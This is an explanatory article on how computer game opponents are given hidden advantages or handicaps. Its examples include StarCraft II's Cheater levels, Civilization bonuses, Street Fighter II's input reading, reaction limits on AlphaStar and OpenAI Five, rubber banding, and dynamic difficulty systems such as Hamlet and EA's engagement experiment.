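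Many computer opponents have been able to see some of what the fog of war hides from players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) notes that the built-in AI of the original StarCraft had information that a normal player lacks. A player in the forum thread *Podcast Episode 8* says that before Civilization IV, the computer in that series had access to the locations of hidden units and of resources that would appear later. Fans who write their own opponents also give them hidden information. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) describes Green Tea AI, a fan-made opponent that used more sophisticated tactics than Blizzard's but still revealed the whole map to itself.

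StarCraft II openly labels its computer opponents that cheat. The game came out in 2010 with six difficulty levels, the hardest called Insane. Its first expansion added two ordinary levels and replaced Insane with three marked "Cheater". Researchers number the resulting ten levels and often treat level 7 as the strongest fair opponent, as *JEV-Star* (2026) does. The last column of the table gives rough equivalents in Blizzard's leagues for human players, taken from *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026). The leagues run from Bronze through Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond and Master to Grandmaster.

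| Level | Advantage | Approximate league |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, Very Easy to Elite | None | Low Bronze to low Gold |
| 8, Cheater (Vision) | Sees the player's units | Middle Gold |
| 9, Cheater (Resources) | Also gets extra income later in the match | High Gold |
| 10, Cheater (Insane) | Sees the player's units and gets extra income throughout | Low Platinum |

The better sources agree that the extra income is 40%, though players quote various figures. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* reports that workers of the original Insane opponent brought back 40% more minerals per trip than any others. The StarCraft Wiki lists 2 extra minerals per trip for the newer levels, which is also 40% because a normal load is 5. The extra minerals don't come out of the deposit, so a deposit that would give the player 1,000 minerals gives the computer 1,400.

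If the league estimates are about right, all these advantages together lift the opponent from low Gold to low Platinum. Three leagues of human players are still above it, and research programs have beaten all three Cheater levels. Seeing the map raises the opponent only one step on that scale. One likely reason is that information helps a script only if the script has a rule that uses it. An opponent that sees the player's hidden army can move its own soldiers to meet it, but without a rule for recognising traps, it can still walk into one it saw the player set.

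A computer opponent that can see the whole map can seem skilled to the player. In a thread on Blizzard's forum, *AlphaStar Program Change In Versus AI Mode*, a player describes splitting an army to attack two places at once, finding defenders at both, and feeling as if they were facing a professional. The computer might have guessed or scouted the plan, as a good opponent would, but even a poor opponent might have defended both places if it could see the two halves of the army coming.

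### How a small bonus compounds

A 40% larger load sounds modest, but in most strategy games income buys more income. As an illustration, take an invented economy where all the money goes into hiring workers. If there are w workers, each earns i coins per turn and a new one costs c coins, then the number of workers grows at a rate of

(i / c) × w

A 40% increase in i therefore makes the whole economy grow 40% faster. If the player's economy doubles every 20 turns, the computer's doubles every 14.3 turns, so in 100 turns the computer's economy doubles seven times and the player's doubles five times.

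| Turn | Player's economy | Computer's economy | Computer's economy divided by player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 8 | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 16 | 48.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 32 | 128 | 4.0 |

The computer ends up four times as large even though both sides followed the same plan. Lower prices work the same way because they reduce c. With prices at 60%, as on Deity, the growth rate in this model would rise by two-thirds, and the computer would be ten times as large after 100 turns.

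The income gap grows more slowly in real games because both sides spend much of their income on soldiers and, in StarCraft II, only so many workers can usefully mine at one base. If both sides have filled the same number of bases with workers, the computer's income advantage returns to about 40%. The gap can still widen if the computer spends its extra income on new bases before the player can afford them.

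The table also suggests that a player can beat such an opponent by attacking early, before the bonus builds up. Suppose the player puts 80% of the economy into an army and the computer only 30%, because its script still favors expansion. The player's army is twice the size of the computer's at turn 20, but with the same percentages it is only two-thirds the size at turn 100.

StarCraft II players found soon after release that the Insane opponent was vulnerable to early attacks despite its income bonus. *Starcraft 2 Insane AI Rushing Guide* (Hague, 2011) describes such attacks for several match-ups. In a note at the top, Hague warns that patch 1.1 seemed to have changed how Insane dealt with early attacks, and that most of the methods no longer worked against it. He thought they should still work against Very Hard and below, and one all-out Zerg attack still seemed to beat Insane. Blizzard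 had to change the opponent's behaviour to fix its early weakness.

In Civilization IV, the computer's extra starting units also protect it from early attacks. In *What makes Deity difficult?*, gavenkoa asked other players why Deity is so much harder than Immortal, the level below, where the computer needs 80% of the usual production for units and buildings. One player replied that an early attack with ordinary warriors has decent odds on levels up to Emperor, and one with chariots up to Immortal. On Deity, the computer has four extra defenders from the first turn, and players report that it also starts with a second settler, the unit that founds a city. It can have two cities within about five turns, while a computer opponent on Immortal may take 20 turns to produce its second settler.

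### What the bonuses do for the player

The strongest argument for bonuses is that they take little work to add and are easy to adjust. A studio can turn one working opponent into nine difficulty levels by editing a table. Players can adjust the levels too. In the forum thread *which file governs ai difficulty bonuses*, someone who wanted a setting between Emperor and Immortal in Civilization VI calculated that this meant raising the computer's production and gold bonus per level from 20 to 25, and its science and culture bonus from 8 to 10. Advanced Civ, an unofficial version of Civilization IV, can give the computer a budget to spend on units and technologies. A player in gavenkoa's thread estimates that the usual starting extras are worth around 750 points and suggests 500 for an easier game.

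Bonuses also keep a program challenging for good players who can beat it without them. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* describes Blizzard's built-in opponents as fairly simplistic and meant mainly to help beginners learn. Without the Cheater levels, players who could beat level 7 would have had no harder opponent offline.

The usual complaint is that raising the difficulty doesn't make the opponent play any better. PCGamesN's *The Civilization series has a difficulty problem* objects that the rivals in earlier Civilization games don't get smarter on higher levels, "they just get bonuses". According to Game8's guide to Civilization VII, the newest game in the series, its six levels still change the computer's income, starting units and combat strength but not its behaviour.

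Players who move up a level therefore practise beating an opponent that plays the same way but has a larger bonus. They learn when the bonus matters most and plan around it. Acluewithout, a player on the CivFanatics forum, says the computer in Civilization VI gets so much of its bonus at the start that once a human has overtaken it, it can't catch up or threaten them again. He concluded that even eight more levels would leave the game too easy. More of the same bonus would make only the opening harder.

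A large bonus can also hide how badly the opponent plays. One player who answered gavenkoa tested this by removing the Deity opponents' extra settler and worker, then ending turn after turn without interfering. The computer civilizations did badly even though they kept their discounts, and he thought no regular Deity player would need to fear them. Another says that the Deity opponent runs its economy like a player on Noble, and that its growing discounts mostly make up for this. A third says Deity feels more like Immortal at the slowest game speed, because the computer is so bad at war and armies have more time to fight before either side can replace them. These are impressions, and the players disagree about whether the settler or the discounts matter more.

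Some designers have combined bonuses with better decisions. In Galactic Civilizations, a space strategy series, the computer first uses its full abilities at the "Tough" level, according to the Galactic Civilizations Wiki. On the highest levels, it also gets economic and military bonuses. NullBot, one of the opponents in Warzone 2100, follows a fixed line of research on Easy and adapts its research on harder levels.

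It isn't clear how much players would notice if studios put more of their effort into opponents' decisions. *5226 Dissertation on Creating Challenging AI in Games* (2025) tested several kinds of opponent with human players, who found one that predicted the outcome of battles, using a formula based on the strength of the two armies, more challenging than one that cheated. The result must depend on the size of the cheat, though, since any opponent becomes unbeatable if its bonus is large enough. A fairer comparison would adjust the bonus until both opponents won equally often, then ask people which one they would rather play again.

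## Reaction speed and precision beyond human limits

A computer opponent that reads the game state directly can respond to an attack in the next frame and hit its target exactly, unless designers slow it down. It has this advantage by default, whereas designers have to add extra income deliberately. In games that depend on timing, fast and precise reactions can matter more than any price discount the designers give it.

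### Street Fighter II

In Street Fighter II (Capcom, 1991), two characters fight with punches, kicks and special moves such as fireballs. Many players suspected that the computer's fighters cheated. An anonymous programmer, who is rebuilding the game for modern systems in a project called SF2 Platinum, reverse-engineered the original, meaning that he or she worked out its rules from the finished program. Kotaku Australia quotes the findings at length in *Just How Badly Did Street Fighter 2's AI Cheat?*

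The computer's fighters follow short scripts. Each fighter has different scripts for each opponent and for particular situations, such as an incoming fireball. A script can make the fighter attack, walk or jump somewhere, or wait for a timer or a condition, and can contain simple if-rules. In one of Ryu's easy routines, he throws three fireballs, and if all three hit and leave the player dizzy, he runs up and throws the player.

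The program answers an attack by reading a number stored with the attacker's animation and choosing a suitable script. It can read this number as soon as the player presses the button, one frame before the attack appears on screen. The computer also performs "charge" moves without charging. A human playing Guile has to hold the joystick down for a moment before the flash kick, so the player can't do it while walking forward. The computer's Guile can, because the kick is a single instruction in the script. For the same reason, the computer never fumbles the input, as Game Developer notes.

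Players had guessed some of this. In the comments on Nintendo Life's *How the CPU Used to Cheat in Street Fighter II* (2019), one reader remembers that the computer always seemed to have the exact counter to whatever they had just pressed. Another says they knew it could repeat charge moves without a pause. The code supports both claims, although the computer can react only after the player presses a button.

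Other suspicions have less evidence. A reader of the Kotaku article thought the computer's hits did more damage on later stages. *Street Fighter II CPU AI* (Dr. Ivo, 2011), a forum thread, describes a separate attempt to reverse-engineer the game, which found that damage is partly random and that the game reduces it heavily towards the end of a match. Random damage could make the opponent seem stronger to a losing player, but the thread includes no code or figures to check.

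Desk, an expert on fighting games, made a video comparing the same situations against the computer and against a human. Kotaku Australia reports that the computer's fighters briefly became invincible and could recover from dizziness in 12 frames, a fifth of a second. Such footage can show that the computer has an advantage, but not which rule in the program produces it.

The one-frame early look gives the computer only 16.7 milliseconds, much less than it gains from not needing time to react. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, put the average human reaction time to something seen at about 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames, and consider 12 frames the fastest plausible. If a kick lands 10 frames after the button press, an average person would only begin to block 5 frames after being hit. They have to guess that the kick is coming, while the computer can wait until it sees the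 kick start.

Instant reactions can also make an opponent easier to fool. Another of Kotaku's readers said the computer in Tekken, a later fighting series, blocked high and low attacks so reliably that players had to bait it with a feint. The reader thought practising feinting this way could make someone worse against humans, who have to guess.

### Delays for learning agents

Reaction time became a research problem when learning agents started to beat professionals at fighting games. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent trained to play Super Smash Bros. Melee, in which fighters try to knock each other off a platform. The agent read positions and speeds from the game's memory rather than from the screen image. The researchers took it to two tournaments after it had trained against itself for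 two weeks. Against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th, the agent scored 65 knockouts in total and the humans scored 36.

The agent reacted in 2 frames, or 33 milliseconds, which Firoiu and colleagues call the main criticism of their work. They note that their character, Captain Falcon, is badly suited to exploiting fast reactions because his attacks take around 15 frames to become active. His slow attacks do limit the advantage, but fast reactions also help him dodge and block. When the researchers added a delay, they could still train fairly strong agents at 2 or 4 frames, but performance dropped sharply at around 6 to 10 frames.

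*At Human Speed* explains why a delay is so damaging. The researchers put each action the agent chooses into a queue, and the game executes it several steps later. By then the opponent may have jumped, started an attack or been knocked away, so the agent has to choose an action for a situation it hasn't seen. It also has to account for the actions already in the queue. With 54 possible actions, as in the 2017 agent, six queued actions can form about 25 billion sequences.

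The researchers gave the agent a second neural network that predicted the next state from the current state and the next queued action. The agent ran this network once for each queued action to estimate the state in which its new action would take effect. People seem to do something similar when they catch a ball, since they have to move before they can see where it will end up.

They tested the agents against Professor Pro, the best player in the UK and 41st in the world. With a delay of 12 frames and no prediction, an agent lost all six games. An agent with the same delay and prediction won three and lost five, despite having less than half the training time. A version with a delay of 14 frames won two and lost five. The samples are small, but the contrast with 2017 suggests that much of the earlier agent's strength depended on its reaction speed. A program may not need to learn if it is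 fast enough. Firoiu and colleagues mention a hand-written opponent for the same game that played almost perfectly against humans in a limited setting, with no limit on its reaction speed.

Other researchers made a delay part of the rules. FightingICE, a fighting game built for competitions between programs, shows each program the game as it was 15 frames earlier. *Enhanced Rolling Horizon Evolution Algorithm with Opponent Model Learning* (2020) describes this as a way to simulate human reaction time. The program still has to choose one of 56 actions within a single frame.

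*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave agents playing Blade & Soul an average delay of 230 milliseconds to match the reaction time of the game's professionals. Agents and humans also used the same character class and skills. An aggressive agent beat professionals 11–1, a balanced one lost 5–7 and a defensive one drew 5–5. All three had the same delay, so the large difference in their results must have had another cause, most likely their style of play.

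### AlphaStar's first matches

Delaying a program's reactions doesn't limit how much it can do once it responds. This became a public dispute after DeepMind's program AlphaStar played StarCraft II against professionals in December 2018. It beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), each 5–0. TLO played Protoss, one of the game's three races, but specialised in another.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results on 24 January and reported that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. AlphaStar received a list of all the units it could see anywhere on the map, while a human sees only one part of the map in detail and has to keep moving the camera. Fog of war still hid the other units, so AlphaStar couldn't see hidden armies as the AI on Blizzard's Cheater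 levels can.

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map. Five days later, it wrote in a note added to the graph of action rates that keys that repeat a command rapidly had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's.

An average can hide such bursts. If a program made 200 actions per minute for nine and a half minutes of a ten-minute game, and 1,000 per minute during six five-second battles, it would average 240 actions per minute. That is well below MaNa's average, even though the program would make about 83 actions in each battle.

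In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined what the players did with their actions. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute than MaNa, both on average (180 against 270) and in their fastest five seconds (495 against 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, without giving either a new command. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while moving separate units, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground, all with perfect accuracy.

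Korzekwa then looked at 15 recorded games between professionals. Their five-second peaks often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but were usually 200 to 350 during it. After discounting repeated clicks and commands to buildings, he found no one who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and every game it won against MaNa included a peak of nearly 500. One of the professionals won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

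This is good evidence that AlphaStar's speed affected the result, and Korzekwa thinks it was probably the main reason for the wins. But he warns that he isn't an expert on the game, had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, and used software that sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. The recordings also can't show what would have happened at a lower speed, because AlphaStar might have found another way to win.

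In the live exhibition on 24 January, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news thread on a StarCraft site, attributes his win to careful scouting and an army that countered AlphaStar's favourite unit. One reader objected to the headline and suggested counting 10–0 for the agents that saw the whole map and 0–1 for the one with a camera.

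The camera may not account for the whole difference in results, because the new version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, it was almost as strong as an equivalent agent without a camera, but that leaderboard only compared agents with each other, so it couldn't reveal a weakness that only a human would find. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training both contributed. The agent seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, which fits the camera explanation. He also couldn't rule out that MaNa had found a flaw that the earlier agents shared.

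### The later limits

DeepMind changed the conditions before AlphaStar played the public on Blizzard's official servers. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), AlphaStar played every game through a camera view and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds.

The cap of 264 agent actions per minute is higher than it sounds, because a single agent action can select units, choose an ability for them and pick a target. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) explains that the game may count this as up to three actions. In principle, the program could reach 792 actions per minute on the game's counter, although it had to use part of its allowance to move the camera. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* reports that DeepMind also set limits over longer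 periods to keep the average reasonable.

The table compares the effective actions per minute of AlphaStar and human players, as counted by the game. The middle two columns give the rate that each side exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, 99.9% | Humans, 99.9% | AlphaStar, highest | Humans, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 | 571 | 873 |
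| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar now had a slightly higher average than the humans and much lower peaks. The human peaks are hard to interpret because even this count seems to include easy repetition. Zerg players can hold down one key to turn a large group of larvae into soldiers, which probably explains the figure of 4,166. Korzekwa looked at games from people who believed they had played AlphaStar on the public servers and found peaks of up to 380 actions per minute outside combat.

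AlphaStar also had two delays. It took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, and it set the time of its next observation in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later. If the gaps between observations were all equal, AlphaStar would observe an unexpected event 185 milliseconds after it happened, on average, and respond about 295 milliseconds after it happened. Uneven gaps would make the average longer, because more events fall into the long ones.

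AlphaStar's precision still differed from a human's in some ways. It could select any set of units anywhere on the map, while a human has to prepare groups in advance. It could also target places outside the camera view more accurately than a human. Inside the view it was less accurate than a human, because it chose targets from a 256 by 256 grid of points covering the whole map.

Under these conditions, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of ranked players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it was in the top 0.15% of the European region's 90,000 players, or roughly the top 135. Its opponents didn't know that they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

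The result is weaker than two 5–0 victories over professionals might have suggested, but it is better evidence of how well AlphaStar made decisions. Before DeepMind published the final ratings, Korzekwa estimated that the program was winning most of its games against Grandmasters but wouldn't be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. TLO said that the program's control was precise but didn't feel superhuman, and that the games felt fair. He was well placed to judge the program, but he had also helped to set its limits and was an author of the paper.

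Vinyals and colleagues also tested the limits separately by training smaller groups of agents on one map with one race. Halving the normal action limit barely changed an agent's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on results (1,536 instead of 1,540). With a tenth of the limit, the rating fell to 1,145. Agents with no limit reached only 1,392, which means an agent with the normal limit would be expected to score about 70% against them. The researchers suggest that the faster agents may have focused on perfecting small battles during training instead of learning varied strategies. In another test, using agents that had only imitated human games, the camera view reduced wins against Blizzard's Elite opponent from 96% to 87%.

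### OpenAI Five's reaction time

OpenAI faced the same question with OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In 2018, OpenAI lengthened the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. At 60 frames a second, this raised the delay from about 5 frames to 12, the fastest human reaction that Firoiu and colleagues consider plausible.

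The version that beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019 chose an action on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second. That is one decision every 133 milliseconds for each hero, or up to 450 per minute. Reaction time can be longer than the interval between decisions, because a program can decide often while acting on old information.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues say in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that they gave the program only information a human could also get. But the program received all of it at once at each decision, while a human has to click around the map and on individual heroes to see it. The researchers don't believe this significantly biased the comparison with humans. They offer no experiment to support that, and AlphaStar's results with and without a camera suggest that such differences in access to information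 can matter.

### What a fair test has to limit

A fair test of a program's decisions has to limit reaction speed, action rate, precision and view separately, because a program can meet one limit and still have an inhuman advantage elsewhere. AlphaStar's 350-millisecond delay didn't prevent bursts of actions in combat, because a program can plan a series of actions that are all slightly late. A cap on action rate would still allow 22 perfectly aimed commands in five seconds, whereas a human might misclick several. Even a slow, imprecise program would have an advantage if it could watch the whole map while its opponent had to choose where to look.

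A program's rate of actions needs limits over both short and long periods. A limit per minute alone permits bursts, and a limit per five seconds alone would let a program play a whole game at a pace that a human can keep up only briefly. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an action, since a program can do in one step what takes a human several key presses.

A competition can restrict what a program perceives much more severely than a camera view does. *Enhanced DareFightingICE Competitions* (2024) describes the successor to the FightingICE contest, in which programs receive only the game's sound and have to work out from it what the opponent is doing. This removes their perfect knowledge of positions, but it makes the comparison with ordinary human players, who can see the screen, less direct.

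No set of limits will satisfy everyone. Vinyals and colleagues say there is no generally accepted idea of fairness in real-time matches between humans and computers, so they consulted professional players and Blizzard. Canaan and colleagues argue that a program would have to be human, or very close to it, in its body, mind and social life for "human-level" to mean anything. An imperfect test can still rule out particular explanations for a win, as the cap on AlphaStar's actions did.

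### Speed as part of the skill

Some people think that limiting a program's speed removes part of what the game tests. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that people can physically click fast enough to control units one by one, at least if they know in advance where to click, but are slower in a real game because they have to work out what to do. The commenter compares this to speed chess, where a strong program beats a human by finding good moves faster, regardless of how quickly either can move the pieces.

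Korzekwa's figures partly fit this argument. Professionals act much faster when they give routine commands than when they fight, so finger speed isn't the only limit on how fast they fight. But combat also requires accurate mouse movements, and the recordings don't show whether thinking or aiming slows the players down. The argument also works better for StarCraft than for a fighting game in which a program blocks a kick within two frames. Blocking a kick takes very little thought, and the human loses because the signal from eye to hand takes too long.

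Whether to limit a program's speed depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to show whether the program can win a tournament under the existing rules, speed counts like any other strength. Korzekwa is more interested in whether AI can make better decisions than people, since everyone already knows that computers are fast. Vinyals and colleagues add that StarCraft's designers built the game around human limits, so removing those limits changes the game.

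*FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment based on a simple fighting game, lets researchers set the agents' reaction delay. With no delay, the trained agents only reacted to each other's moves. As the delay increased, they could rely less on reacting and had to predict more of the attacks. With a very long delay, their play became almost random.

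## Adjusting the opponent to the player

Settings such as a 40% income bonus or a 12-frame reaction delay stay the same for the whole match, whoever is playing. The designer must guess the right values in advance, and a player who picks the wrong level is soon bored or losing. Many games therefore measure how the player is doing and change the difficulty during play. Midway did this as early as 1975 in Gun Fight, a duel between two human players. Whenever one player shot the other, the game gave the player who was hit a new object to hide behind, such as a cactus.

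### Rubber banding

In racing games, the best-known method is rubber banding. The computer's cars speed up when they are behind the player and slow down when they are ahead, as if an elastic band connected them. A simple version uses the formula

opponent's speed = base speed × (1 + k × the player's lead)

The lead is in metres and is negative when the player is behind. The number k sets the strength of the band.

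Suppose the base speed is 100 km/h, k is 0.001 per metre and the player drives at a steady 110 km/h. The computer's car starts at 100 km/h, so the player pulls away. When the lead reaches 50 metres, the computer's car is doing 105 km/h. At 100 metres it would match the player's 110 km/h, so the lead settles there.

| Time since the start | Lead without rubber banding | Lead with rubber banding |
|---|---|---|
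| 1 minute | 167 m | 81 m |
| 2 minutes | 333 m | 96 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 m | 100 m |
| 1 hour | 10,000 m | 100 m |

Skill still makes some difference, since a player who averages 120 km/h finishes 200 metres ahead instead of 100. But each extra km/h adds only 10 metres to the final lead, whether the race lasts five minutes or an hour. After the first two minutes, driving fast only keeps the lead from shrinking.

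The formula also rewards staying behind until the end. If a second driver cruises at 95 km/h for the first nine minutes of a ten-minute race, the computer's car slows down too and stays 50 metres ahead. In the last minute, the driver speeds up to 110 km/h, overtakes after about 15 seconds and wins by 72 metres. The first driver, who drove fast for the whole race, won by 100 metres, only 28 metres more.

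Mistakes also do more damage near the end. A driver who is 100 metres ahead and spins to a stop loses the whole lead in about 3.4 seconds, and has time to rebuild it early in the race but not on the last lap. A temporary speed boost is also best saved for the finish, because the band cancels most of any early gain within a minute. Mario Kart gives players another reason to hang back, because drivers near the back of the field get more powerful items.

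Designers accept these distortions because a race is dull if the other cars are out of sight. They can limit the distortions by capping the adjustment. If the computer's car in the example were capped at 105 km/h, the player's lead would keep growing by about 83 metres a minute once it had passed 50 metres. A cap can also stop the car from gaining an unfair advantage by going faster than its engine should allow.

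### Predicting when a player will fail

Rubber banding is a simple form of dynamic difficulty adjustment, changing the difficulty during play according to how the player is doing. More elaborate systems repeatedly measure the player's performance, predict whether the player is about to fail, and intervene if so. The horror game Resident Evil 4 (2005) grades the player from 1 to 10 and uses the grade to set how enemies behave and how much damage they do. On the Normal setting, the player starts at 4 and can drop to 2 or climb to 7.

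Hunicke and Chapman describe the prediction step in detail in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*. Their system, Hamlet, runs inside the engine of the shooter Half-Life and looks for players who are "flailing", which usually means they keep running short of something they need, such as health.

Hamlet records how much damage the player takes from moment to moment, then calculates the average per second (μ) and the standard deviation (σ), a measure of how much the damage varies. Over t seconds, the total damage has an average of μt and a standard deviation of σ√t, and it roughly follows a bell curve. The chance that a player with health z will run out is therefore

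1 − Φ((z − μt) / (σ√t))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For example, a player with 45 health takes 3 points of damage per second on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The chance of running out is 21% after 10 seconds of fighting, 50% after 15 and 71% after 20.

The calculation assumes that the chance of a hit is constant and doesn't depend on earlier hits. That is doubtful in a shooter, where a player caught in the open often takes several hits in a row. Hunicke and Chapman also note that the method works best for the near future.

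Hamlet can change enemies that are already attacking, for instance by making their shots less accurate. This works quickly, but players may notice that an enemy has suddenly become worse. Hamlet can also change things the player hasn't seen yet, such as the type of enemy or the health packs in the next room. Players are less likely to notice these changes, but the effect is harder to predict, and a bad guess may require another correction.

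The designer chooses the system's goal. Under the "Comfort Zone" policy, Hamlet is meant to keep the player at around 50% health, with occasional swings to 25% or 75%. Under the "Discomfort Zone" policy, meant for experienced players, the target is 15% or 20% most of the time. To allow for trial and error, Hamlet is also supposed to take into account how often the player has died in the same place and how often it has already helped. Hunicke and Chapman hadn't finished all of this when they wrote. They planned to attach heart-rate monitors to players and compare the game with and without adjustment, but they report no results.

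### Electronic Arts' experiment

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue, Wu and colleagues at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) argue that systems like Hamlet rescue players from immediate trouble without considering the long term. Their own system tries to maximise the total number of rounds a person plays before quitting for good. They tested it on players of a commercial mobile puzzle game with more than two hundred levels, in which players swap coloured pieces to line up three of a kind.

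For each level and each attempt at it, the expected number of rounds still to come, including the current one, is

1 + w × (1 − q_win) × R_next + (1 − w) × (1 − q_loss) × R_retry

Here w is the chance of winning the round, and q_win and q_loss are the chances that the player quits after a win or a loss. R_next is the expected number of rounds from the start of the next level, and R_retry is the expected number from another attempt at the current level. The program works backwards from the last level, choosing the w that gives the highest total at each step.

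Suppose R_next is 50, R_retry is 52, and 2% of players quit after a win but 10% after a loss. A win leads to an expected 0.98 × 50 = 49 further rounds and a loss to 0.90 × 52 = 46.8, so the program should make the round as easy as it can. If only 3% quit after a loss, a loss leads to 50.4 further rounds, and the program should make the round as hard as it can. Unless the two values are equal, the best choice is always one of these extremes. Players who tend to keep playing after a loss get harder rounds, because every repeated attempt counts as another round played.

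The system adapted to individual players only to a limited extent, because Xue and colleagues estimated the chance of quitting from averages for each level and attempt. They counted anyone who stayed away for seven days as having quit. Two people on their third attempt at the same level got the same target difficulty, even if one was much better at the game.

The program changed the difficulty by choosing among 100 starting arrangements of the board. On one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest arrangement and 15% with the hardest. The researchers wanted a change that players wouldn't notice, because they reasoned that players would feel less proud of finally winning if the game visibly lowered the goal after several failures.

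The experiment began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. The control group got random boards, as in the ordinary game, and the other group got boards that the system chose. The table shows how much more the group with chosen boards played per day, after correcting for group size.

| Phase | Share of players with adjusted boards | Extra rounds, iOS | Extra rounds, Android | Extra minutes, iOS | Extra minutes, Android |
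|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, about a month | 10% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 2, about a month | 40% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| 3, about four months so far | 70% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

Xue and colleagues attribute the weaker first phase to a lack of data about the boards and when players quit. Because it had a random control group, the experiment is good evidence that choosing the boards kept people playing, but it didn't measure whether they enjoyed the game more.

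The two groups spent about the same amount of money. Xue and colleagues suggest that the players who stayed because of the system were unlikely to spend much anyway. A later experiment on a similar puzzle game involved more than 300,000 players over 12 weeks, according to Columbia Business School. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023) found that its players bought less during an easier round, since they had less need to pay for help, but spent more overall because they kept playing.

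Hidden adjustment also makes a player's success harder to interpret. Someone who clears a level on the tenth attempt may have improved or may have got an easier board. Players who discover the adjustment can exploit it. One game set each level's difficulty from the player's results on the previous few levels, and players learned to do badly on purpose before the hard ones. Other players suspect that publishers use hidden adjustment against them. In 2020, plaintiffs in a US class action accused EA of using dynamic difficulty in its sports games to sell more packs of virtual athletes. EA called the claims baseless, and the plaintiffs dropped the case in 2021.

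### Why tougher enemies seem smarter

Difficulty also affects how intelligent players think an opponent is. In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 conference talk, Butcher and Griesemer reported two tests of Halo by its studio, Bungie, in which one group faced weak enemies and the other faced tough ones. For its tests, Bungie usually had 25 to 35 people who had never played the game play for an hour and then fill in a questionnaire.

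| Answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |

In groups of that size, 8% is two or three people and 43% is 11 to 15, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance. Butcher and Griesemer's slides sum up the lesson as "Smarter = Tougher" and "Tougher = Smarter". The slides list enemies' lifespan as one part of difficulty but don't list everything that changed between the tests, so another change may have contributed.

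Enemies can seem more intelligent without making better decisions. An enemy that survives longer has more time to take cover, throw grenades or retreat, so players may have seen more of what it could already do. They may also have assumed that anything hard to kill must be clever.

Players also missed or misread behaviour the designers had added on purpose. Early versions of Halo's enemies paused briefly before reacting to the player, to give people time to attack first or back away. Players thought the pause was a bug that made the enemies look stupid, so Bungie removed it. The cowardly grunts ran away when their leader died, but at first nobody noticed, so Bungie made them wave their arms, scream and sometimes shout that their leader was dead. The designers estimated that even then, fewer than a third of players connected the retreat with the leader's death.

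The speakers said they had called their talk *The Illusion of Intelligence* for a reason. They told the audience they had no tips for making enemies actually intelligent, because they didn't know how.

### Making a chess program play like a weaker human

Chess programs have the opposite problem, since the best ones are far too strong for any human. A simple way to weaken one is to replace some of its moves with random ones. At a rate of 10%, the program makes about four random moves in a 40-move game, any of which may lose a piece, and plays the other 36 at full strength. The human therefore faces an opponent that plays like a grandmaster most of the time but occasionally gives away a piece as valuable as a queen for no reason.

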